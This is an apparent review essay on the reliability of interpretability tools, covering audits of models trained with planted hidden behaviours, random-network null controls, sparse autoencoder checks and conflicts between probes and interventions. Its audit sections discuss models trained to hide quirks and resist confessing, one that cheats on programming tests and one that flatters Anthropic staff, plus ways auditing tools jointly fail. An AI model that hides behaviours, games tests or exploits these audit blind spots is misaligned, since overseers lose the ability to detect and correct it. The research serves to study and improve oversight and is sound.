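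Sheshadri and colleagues report results for every tool on every model, which shows some of the overlap between tools. One model trained on documents was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. Chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, dictionary features in 8, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, in 14. Two of the behavioural tools revealed it in 15 runs each. Tools that work in very different ways would therefore have pointed to the same correct answer.

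All five tools that used activations failed to help with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Making the model write user messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 for another, because the invented users kept claiming to work there. Three of the five tools read activations from the same 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the behaviour may never have been active. In that case, the three tools' negative results would have matched because they used the same prompts.

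The same agent also interpreted the results from all the tools. On a model that cheated on programming tests, some dictionary features were directly related to the cheating, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Petri, an automated set of behavioural tests, accurately described another model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery. An agent that misreads good evidence will do so whichever tool produced it, so tools that are independent in principle can still lead to correlated errors.

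Adding a tool could make the agent worse at identifying some behaviours. With Petri's summaries, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it identified a behaviour about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries put about a third as many questions of their own to the model. Running the two investigations separately and comparing the results might have kept the strengths of both.

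AuditBench measures how often tools miss a planted behaviour, but it can't fully validate them. Every model in the main comparison had something to find, and a run could succeed despite nine wrong guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often tools would report a planted behaviour in a harmless model. Measuring false alarms requires networks with nothing to find, such as those with random weights.

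### Does success on planted behaviour carry over?

Tool scores in AuditBench depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which learned their planted behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, none of the 12 tools beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine did worse than chat alone.

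One possible reason is that some of these models showed their behaviour more strongly than others. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by adjusting the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways, producing 61 models. The most realistic way was to alter part of the data used in a model's original training and repeat that stage, whereas the usual method trains a finished model on new examples of the quirk. They trained another 96 models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk.

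Later experiments used activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a refinement of it called the Jacobian lens. Scores still varied widely between models that showed the same quirk about equally often. The planting methods that made a quirk easiest to find also differed by quirk, tool and base model. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences, since retraining one family of models with the data in a different order made little difference.

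Some models were hard for several tools at once. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of attempts on the directly trained models, but in only 16.3 per cent on those trained on another model's outputs, and the other tools showed similar declines. For activation oracles and steering, the more realistic training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for nearly every quirk and base model. Szablewski and colleagues scored each tool separately, on different scales, and didn't count joint failures. Still, the pattern suggests that the tools share an assumption. In the main tests, all four relied on differences in activations between the altered model and its original, and three used the same set of differences. If training changes those activations only slightly, all four can fail together. Developers auditing a new model also often have no suitable original for this comparison.

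Planted quirks may also be easier to find than natural ones. Julian Minder and colleagues found that the narrow training used to plant them leaves readable traces in the activations, and that mixing in unrelated data makes the quirk harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues found a less consistent effect in eight comparisons using activation oracles, where mixing lowered the score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

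Zhong and colleagues argue that failures are still informative, because tools that struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed on harder natural ones. This is plausible for tools that work on any network, but less so for dictionary features. Both Pando and AuditBench used public dictionaries trained on the models before the planting. These dictionaries may have no feature for a rule the network learned afterwards, though they might have one for a habit it already had. Planted tests could therefore be too easy for some tools and too hard for others.

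The answer key can also be incomplete. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their agent's transcripts, they found that some models often continued past the end of their own answers and invented a reply from the user. The cause was a mistake in the data for the stronger training against confession, where on average 11.2 per cent of the pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, a tool that reported this behaviour would have been scored as wrong even though it was right.

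Uncertainty about whether error rates carry over matters most when several tools find nothing. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a particular hidden quirk, and three independent tools never raise false alarms. If each tool detects the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time, as activation oracles did on the directly trained models, three negative results reduce the chance to about 5 per cent. But activation oracles succeeded only 5.6 per cent of the time on models trained on the outputs of one of the harder groups. At that rate, three negative results would reduce the chance only to about 17 per cent.

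## Controls with nothing to find, and the assumptions tools share

A null control can measure false alarms, which AuditBench couldn't. The researcher runs a tool where there is nothing to find, so any finding is a false alarm. The usual null control in interpretability is a network with the same architecture as the model being studied but with random weights, so it has learned nothing.

### The dead salmon

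In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 volumes and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in each, about ten will look active even in a dead brain.

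*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. Its opening example runs 300 film-review sentences through BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. Many summaries of the network's activations correlated, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, with whether the sentence was positive. A simple probe on the same activations also beat chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it does not help with probes that do well because random networks preserve a lot of information about their input.

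The paper therefore proposes comparing each result with the same analysis of randomised networks. The researcher picks a score $T$, such as probe accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies scoring at least as high as the trained network}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number of copies can give a significant result.

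The paper tested this on three probing tasks, using 100 randomised copies for each. In the first, probes read sentiment from BERT's activations on 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks, although the gap grew in the later layers. In the second, probes for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) beat those on the randomised networks only in the middle layers.

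The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. This time the randomised copies kept the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model first assigns to tokens. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38 per cent after passing through random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so the model learns something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain.

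These probes were right that the information was present, because much of a word's part of speech is available from the word itself and random layers don't destroy it. But their success doesn't show that the network had learned to compute it. Beating the randomised network doesn't show what a probe is tracking, either. A random network contains no information about which country Chicago is in, so the truth probes on plain city sentences would easily pass this test even if they were tracking how probable each sentence was.

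Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and shuffle the labels. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, used BERT's word embeddings to predict the properties that people associate with words (such as what a dog eats). On one standard dataset, the score was 0.25 with the real properties, 0.10 with shuffled ones and 0.01 with random noise. The paper describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but its own figures contradict this. The shuffled properties still scored ten times as high as noise, which suggests that part of the real score reflects how the dataset is laid out. Randomizing only each word's category lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.23, but changing one kind of property might not affect the overall score much even if the method worked.

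*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats null controls as a low bar. It argues more broadly that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well, and that more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. It asks researchers to state their question and the explanations they considered, report their uncertainty, and list all the explanations that remain. The paper answers the objection that the field just needs better methods by arguing that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies added one at a time.

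### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they used the trained model, the model before training, and two versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. One of these kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

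They then sampled 100 dictionary features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each feature from the passages where it was most active. The same model then used the label to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. The scores for the random networks were much closer to the trained network's than to the control's, which were near chance. The gap between trained and random networks shrank as the models grew.

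Most features in the random networks seem to have detected single words, such as "papers" or "trainers". A label that mentions the word is correct, so it scores well, but it describes the text and gives hardly any information about what the network computes. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. This number rose in later layers of the trained models, as we'd expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but not in the random ones. They claim only that average label scores fail to show a difference between trained and random models, which leaves open whether autoencoders find more in the trained ones.

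Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the network intact. They trained dictionaries on Google's Gemma-2-2B but held some of the directions at or near random starting values. They compared these dictionaries with normally trained ones on four scores that researchers often cite together as evidence for a dictionary.

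| Score | Normal dictionary | Dictionary held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations that it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy when one feature predicts a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A researcher who treated these scores as four lines of evidence would have trusted both dictionaries almost equally. But the "near random" dictionaries could still learn. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to its starting point.

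Dictionaries with completely frozen directions are a stricter control, and they did worse than normal dictionaries on two of the four scores. They reproduced 0.58 of the variation, compared with 0.85 for normal dictionaries, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. They still predicted concepts about as well. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept. Concept prediction is therefore the least useful of the four scores as evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own concepts.

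### Mapping any network onto any algorithm

Interventions can also succeed on random networks. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a simple algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm with its intermediate steps and proposes a map from the network's activations to those steps. They then replace the value of one step with its value from a different input, in both the algorithm and the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

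Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, so that each step corresponds to a set of directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the restriction, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute from them whatever the algorithm would have computed.

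They confirmed this on a task where the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler reasoning task, the maps reached over 80 per cent on randomly initialised networks.

The maps needed for a perfect score did become simpler as training went on, which suggests comparing trained and random networks using maps of the same complexity. Sutter and colleagues say that restricting maps to linear functions avoids the problem, but the results then depend on the network storing information linearly, which several other tools also assume.

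### Assumptions that several tools share

*A concept is a single direction.* Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all look for a single direction in activation space. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction puts the days in order, because the week wraps around from Sunday to Monday, and moving far enough along a "later in the week" direction would leave the circle. If a network stored truth in a similar way, a probe, a steering vector and a sparse autoencoder could all miss it, and their shared failure would show only that truth isn't a single direction.

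*The prompts separate the concept from everything else.* Researchers often use one set of contrasting prompts to fit a probe and build a steering vector, then test both on similar prompts. If they used only Marks and Tegmark's plain city sentences, both tools could capture how probable each sentence was, and further tests on similar sentences would seem to confirm the error. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. On that data, no tool could distinguish a neuron that responds to doctors from one that responds to men.

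Tools can also share the assumption that the layer or dictionary being studied contains what we are looking for. Two tools that read the same layer will both miss anything the network computes later. The part-of-speech probes did better on the trained network than on randomised ones only in the middle layers, so several tools applied to the last layer could all have wrongly suggested that training had added nothing.

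Sharing a dictionary is riskier, because reading a feature, steering with it and ablating it all depend on the dictionary having a good feature for the concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries from four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although they reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all of the recovered directions were among the most common, so tools that share such a dictionary would tend to miss the same rare concepts.

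The training text matters too. Lee and colleagues describe a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat-formatted data but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Separate training runs on the same data can also produce different dictionaries.

Steering, ablation and patching along a direction all assume that the intervention leaves the network in a realistic state. But all three can produce activations that never occur on normal input, and later layers may respond to these in ways that have little to do with their usual behaviour. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that adding noise to a prompt before patching can give different results about which components matter than swapping in a different word. They recommend swapping words, partly because noise can disrupt the network's normal processing. Agreement between steering and ablation is weak evidence if both change the output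 through this kind of disruption.

*Nothing compensates for an ablated component.* In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect", in which other parts of a language model make up for an ablated one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a minimal example of the problem. A network has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the output, so the results of the two ablations would agree, and we would conclude that neither component matters. If we instead tested whether one component is enough by ablating the other, we would conclude that whichever one we kept is the whole mechanism.

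A different intervention solves the puzzle. If we set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, so $B$ can't be the whole mechanism. Doing the same to $B$ rules out $A$ alone. Schupbach recommends this kind of experiment. The paper also proves that, if at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding more kinds of question can shrink the set of explanations that do but never enlarge it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

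*The language model that labels features can also judge the labels.* Researchers label features automatically because there are far too many to read by hand. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-referential loop, since language models write the labels and other language models, or the same one, grade them. In Heap and colleagues' random networks, one feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, whereas a person reading the three passages would probably have just written "Stark".

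Kim and colleagues get labels from several models and check whether the labels agree, as social scientists do when several people code the same interviews. They acknowledge that the labelling models may share biases, so they also use several scoring methods and have people inspect selected features. But the scoring methods rely on language models too, so human inspection is the check most likely to catch an error the models share.

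### The subspace patching illusion

The first section gave an example of the problem Makelov and colleagues identified, where patching along a direction changes the output even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. The activations in that example are pairs $(a, b)$. The number $a$ is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones but has no effect. The number $b$ is 0 on ordinary input, but raising it would push the answer towards "TRUE". Suppose also that lowering $b$ would push the answer towards "FALSE", and that the model's normal answer comes from another component.

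Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \big((h_s - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where $h_s$ is the activation from the other run. Let $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so that $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the $a$ axis. Patching from a true sentence, $(1, 0)$, into a false one, $(-1, 0)$, then gives

$$h' = (\cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta)$$

The answer depends on $b$, which is now $\sin 2\theta$. Patching along $a$ alone ($\theta = 0°$) or $b$ alone ($\theta = 90°$) has no effect. The effect is largest at 45°, where the patch sets $b$ using information from $a$.

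This matters because some methods search for the direction that works best when patched. One is distributed alignment search, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes as matching linear subspaces of an activation with the variables of a simpler algorithm. In the example, a search for the largest effect would choose the diagonal.

As the first section noted, a probe would agree with the patch about the diagonal. Steering and ablation would too. Steering along the diagonal raises $b$ and pushes the answer towards "TRUE". Ablation deletes the part of the activation along the diagonal, which turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-1, 0)$ into $(-0.5, 0.5)$. This pushes true sentences towards "FALSE" and false ones towards "TRUE", so the model gets worse, as it would if it relied on the diagonal. The results from all four tools therefore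 support the same false conclusion, that the model normally uses the diagonal to get its answer.

Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in language models, on the task with Mary and John and on factual recall. They gave an example where patching a direction worked because earlier research had already shown where to look, and they didn't conclude that researchers should stop using the method.

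Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, so a test based on it would also reject intuitive explanations that we would want to accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

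The reply is right that the label "illusion" depends on facts that are hard to establish in a real network. In my example, I stipulated that no later layer reads $a$ and that $b$ never varies. In a large model, a direction that seems unused on one set of prompts might be used on another. If $b$ varied with truth in, say, French sentences, the diagonal would be partly real. And if we only want to control the model's answers, the diagonal is enough.

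Even so, the example shows that we can't infer "the model normally uses this direction" from "patching this direction changes the answer". The researcher needs another check, such as patching the whole activation instead of one direction. In the example, that replaces $(-1, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$, leaving $b$ at 0, so the answer doesn't change. When patching part of an activation has a much larger effect than patching all of it, we should suspect that the partial patch has created an unusual state. This check isn't conclusive, because patching the whole activation can also introduce other changes that cancel the effect, but it doesn't require deciding which directions are unused.

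### Choosing tools with little overlap

The table shows which assumptions each tool needs. "Yes" means that the tool can mislead if the assumption is false.

| Tool | Concept is one direction | Prompts isolate the concept | Right layer or dictionary | Network stays in a realistic state | No compensation | Automatic labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
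| Steering along a direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Patching along a direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Patching a whole activation | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Ablating a whole component | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dictionary feature, read only | Yes | Yes, in its training text and examples | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Behavioural test | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

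Every tool depends on the prompts, so switching tools can't fix a bad set. The researcher has to write new prompts, ideally ones that break the correlations in the old set. Switching tools can't fix a poor choice of layers either, although repeating a probe or a patch at several layers often takes little compute.

A linear probe and a steering vector built from it are a poor pair because they share the first three assumptions. A probe and a whole-activation patch are a better pair. They still share the prompts and the layer, but the patch doesn't assume that the concept is one direction, and the probe can't disturb the network. Ablating a whole component is also a reasonable complement to a probe. Ablating only the probe's direction adds less, because it again assumes that the concept is one direction, and it would have confirmed the diagonal in the example.

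## Several tools applied to the same question

Probes and other readout methods often disagree with interventions. In 2026 several groups used both kinds of tool to test claims about ordinary language models. These models had no planted answer to check the results against, so when the tools conflicted, the researchers needed further experiments to work out why.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied how Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judges simple factual statements when the prompt tells it to answer wrongly. They used a truth probe from Lennart Bürger and colleagues. Given one true statement and one false one, the probe scored the true one higher 98 per cent of the time. The model's answers were a much worse guide to which statements were true. In one set of 800 statements, it answered "True" 710 times, and only 40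 per cent of its answers were correct.

The researchers wanted to know which dictionary features the probe reads, and whether the model relies on the same ones. Since a dictionary approximates an activation $h$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each with an activity $f_i$, the score of a probe with weights $w$ splits into one part per feature:

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

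They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each feature's activity would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings, and 22 were in the top 200 of both. We would expect about two in both top 200s by chance, so the rankings are weakly related.

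Next they deleted 16 features at a time and counted how many of the model's answers changed. They also measured how much the probe's score moved.

| Features deleted | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 that contribute most to the probe's score, counting how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 that are high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| The 16 most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
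| The 16 that the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The probe and the ablation seem to conflict on the features most aligned with the probe. Deleting these features moved the probe's score three times as much as deleting the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model depends on something along that direction. The apparent conflict came from ranking features by alignment alone, because a feature that lines up perfectly with the probe adds little to its score if $f_i$ is almost always zero. Once Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the features that contributed most to the probe's score were also the ones whose deletion changed the most answers. The probe and the ablation therefore agreed better than the paper's title suggests,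 and Tiwari and colleagues limit the failure to rankings that ignore activity.

It is less clear what the model uses this direction for. In the set of 800 statements, deleting the features high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The researchers treat this consistency as a sign that the features carry the truth signal, but most of the original answers were "True", so most changes had to go that way. Deleting features that only made the word "True" more likely would also have produced this result.

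### Detecting a concept without expressing it

A model can represent something that doesn't affect its next word. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark. The model may represent the remark as toxic and still continue with the harmless word "removed".

They studied this in Gemma-2-2B using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. For each prompt, they traced which features raised a probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token. They then deleted the features that appeared in only one of the traces.

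Deleting the features specific to the toxicity probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features specific to the next token changed the token every time and moved the probe's score by less than 1. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the probe's features cut its score from 41.9 to 29.8 but also changed the token in a quarter of cases.

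Some of this separation is built into the method, because the researchers chose each set of features for its influence on one outcome and excluded those that influenced both. Deleting the features common to both traces cut the toxicity score by 66 and changed the token in 38 per cent of cases. The researchers also looked only at the next token, so they can't rule out that the toxicity features affect later text. The study is still a good example of a probe and an output test that give different results because they measure different things.

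### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each layer of a large model has dozens of them. Researchers often claim that a particular head has a particular job. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined the evidence behind such claims in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The models answered short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

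Claims that a head has a particular function usually rest on three tests. The head passes the necessity test if ablating it hurts the model's performance on one kind of question more than on others. It passes the decodability test if a simple classifier can tell from its activation what the question asks for. It passes the reversal test if restoring its original activation after the ablation repairs the damage. Quirke added a transfer test. If a head holds the instruction "add", moving its activation into a subtraction question should make the model add.

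Quirke ablated five heads in Qwen, which divided the probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by about 6.5 on average, but by no more than 1.6 on any other kind of question. Restoring the leading head's activation on the question's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. These results suggest that this head holds the instruction to add or subtract. Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition question to a matching subtraction question, and the answer to the addition question became about 3.4 times as probable.

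That result would have looked like a success without the control, in which Quirke moved the activation between two questions that asked for the same operation. The probability of the first question's answer rose by a factor of 3.8, and the probabilities of other candidate answers rose too. So the head probably carried general information about the question, and the operation made no visible difference.

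Quirke's main table contains eight heads or groups of heads that passed the other three tests and whose activations mattered while the model processed the question. All eight failed the transfer test. In three cases the controls had similar effects, and in the other five the transfer had almost no effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

Quirke also tried steering on longer calculations such as $(a + b) \times c$. In Qwen, a classifier could easily tell from the activations whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. But steering along the direction that separated them never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, which makes a true success rate above about 11 per cent unlikely. Steering one way hardly affected the output, so that half of the result is weaker.

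The study ran the transfer test with all its controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. It used only 25 questions of each type, and it doesn't give margins of error for all the head results. These gaps are reasons for caution about how general the pattern is, but they don't explain why the control worked better than the real transfer in the clock-time example.

### Dictionary features and steering

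*Recurrence Is Not Enough* found 22 translation features in Gemma 2 under all four combinations of languages. To be selected, a feature had to be active in most of the example prompts, and ablating it had to push the activations in nearly the same direction every time. The study then ablated each feature, or doubled its activity, while the model translated 862 other passages, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

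One of the 22 behaved as a translation feature should. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four combinations, and ablating it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects. The successful feature also worked across 23 combinations of source, target and prompt language, most of which had not been used to find it. It seems to control whether the model starts translating at all. When asked to translate from English into Chinese, the unmodified model failed to produce a translation for 36 per cent of passages. Doubling the feature reduced this to 22 per cent, and ablating it raised it to 53 per cent. Doubling it had little effect on summarising or on picking out names, so it doesn't just improve the model's output in general.

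The study reports the same pattern in Gemma 3, again with one success among 22 candidates, but the result is less clear-cut. In all four combinations, six of the other 21 features also improved translation when doubled and harmed it when ablated, but by smaller amounts. Ablating another feature lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, far more than ablating the successful one did, but doubling that feature also harmed translation. Translation evidently depends on something this feature does, but the feature isn't a switch for translating. The count of one in 22 therefore depends on requiring large effects in both directions. The study also intervened on only one feature at a time, so it doesn't show whether several of the weaker ones do something together.

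Steering can also expose problems with a label that seemed correct. Researchers normally check a label by steering with the feature at one strength, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength. They picked a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

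Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the answers contained a disclaimer. Strong suppression of the feature cut this to 3.1 per cent, as expected from the label. But amplifying the feature also reduced disclaimers, to 34.4 per cent at a moderate strength and to zero at a high one. At the moderate strength, the answers shifted towards the style of a contemplative philosopher, though only 12 of the 96 avoided repeated phrases and had a varied vocabulary. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Moderate suppression lowered the disclaimer rate from 97 to 61 per cent, and every answer used a collective "we", compared with 6 per cent before. Almost all of these answers were fluent. The original label correctly described the text that activates the feature, but only part of how steering it changes the output.

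Nobody knows how common this is. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for similar switches and found none. But at the strengths needed to change Qwen's style, its text was already breaking down, so the screen could easily have missed some.

The usual check for broken text is unreliable. It looks for repeated words and very short outputs, but it missed some cases where the variety of vocabulary had fallen to a third of normal. Researchers who rely on this check can mistake damaged text for a meaningful change in behaviour.

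Another of their experiments shows how ablating features one at a time can mislead. Moderately suppressing any one of three Qwen features, related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at once sometimes produced text with the layout of a recipe but meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed activations equally far in random directions and none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three features. Part of the damage may come simply from pushing harder, because in Llama 3.1 suppressing one feature strongly enough did about as much harm as suppressing three.

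Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested whether features that are good for reading a concept are also good for steering. They gave ten AI agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or earnings reports, and asked each agent to find the best feature for each concept among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write test sentences and see which features were active on them. The benchmark gave each chosen feature two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well its activity separated texts about the concept from other texts, and one for how much steering with it brought the concept into the model's output.

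| | Separating texts | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent on each score | 92.9 | 31.5 |
| Features chosen by experts | 98.9 | 57.8 |

Different agents got the best scores in the two columns. The agents almost matched the experts at finding features that detect a concept, but were far behind on steering. This is partly to be expected, since the agents chose features by their activity. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because some expert features came from a public list of features already known to steer well. The expert features therefore better illustrate the gap between reading and steering. They separate texts almost perfectly but still score only about 58 for steering. Even this gap is hard to interpret, because the two scores measure such different things that equal numbers wouldn't mean equal success.

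Portuguese, the example Tan and colleagues discuss most, shows more agreement between detection and steering than the averages do. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's. Features from four other agents didn't steer at all on six test prompts, and they were also bad detectors. One was more active on an English sentence than on a Portuguese one. For this concept, a more careful readout would have caught most of the features that failed to steer.

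If a dictionary feature detects a concept but doesn't steer the model towards it, the problem may be the dictionary and not the claim. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compares dictionary features with simpler methods on detection and steering, and the simpler methods did better on both. Differences between average activations were among the best detectors, and asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than any method that changed activations. So when a feature fails to steer, a researcher should try a direction computed from labelled examples before concluding that the model has no usable representation of the concept.

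### A probe with causal support in one model out of three

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to classify word pairs as synonyms, antonyms, a word followed by a more general one (dog, animal), a word followed by a more specific one (dog, beagle), or unrelated. They probed the small models Pythia-70M and GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. At the best layer, the probes identified 68 per cent of antonyms in Pythia, 73 per cent in GPT-2 and 98 per cent in Llama. Synonyms were harder to identify, at 49, 54 and 74 per cent.

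They then looked for causal support. For each relation, they selected the few hundred dictionary features with the largest probe weights. They added these features to the activations for unrelated words and checked whether the probe now detected the relation. They also deleted the features from pairs that had the relation.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in pairs assigned to the relation after adding its features (percentage points) | 16 to 25 | 2 to 9 | 66 to 79 |
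| Pairs no longer assigned to the relation after deleting its features (per cent) | 14 to 21 | 4 to 14 | 24 to 62 |

Diera and Scherp measured the interventions' effect on the probe's decision, not on the model's output, as they acknowledge. This weakens the apparent support for the probes, which is strong in Llama and weak in the two small models. Since Diera and Scherp chose the features for their large weights in the probe, adding or deleting them should change the probe's decision whenever the features are active enough. If the antonym probe had learned some other property that antonyms share, the interventions would have shifted that property, and the results would still have matched.

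The Llama result is therefore good evidence that the probe's decisions depend on a few hundred features, but it is little evidence about whether Llama uses the relation when it generates text. A better test of this would be to add the antonym features while the model completes an ordinary sentence and see whether it becomes more likely to produce an antonym. The weak results in the small models are also ambiguous, because the relation may be spread over more features there or the dictionaries may be worse.

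### Locating a fact and editing it

The best-known conflict between two interventions concerns the facts a language model stores, such as the city where a landmark stands. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, to try to find where a model stores facts about a subject. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations one location at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Certain middle layers stood out, and the researchers developed a way to change a fact by editing the weights there.

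In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing helps choose which layer to edit. They found that they could overwrite a fact by editing layers that tracing hadn't identified, and that the tracing results were essentially no help in predicting which layer would be best. In one variant of the task, tracing predicted success somewhat, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

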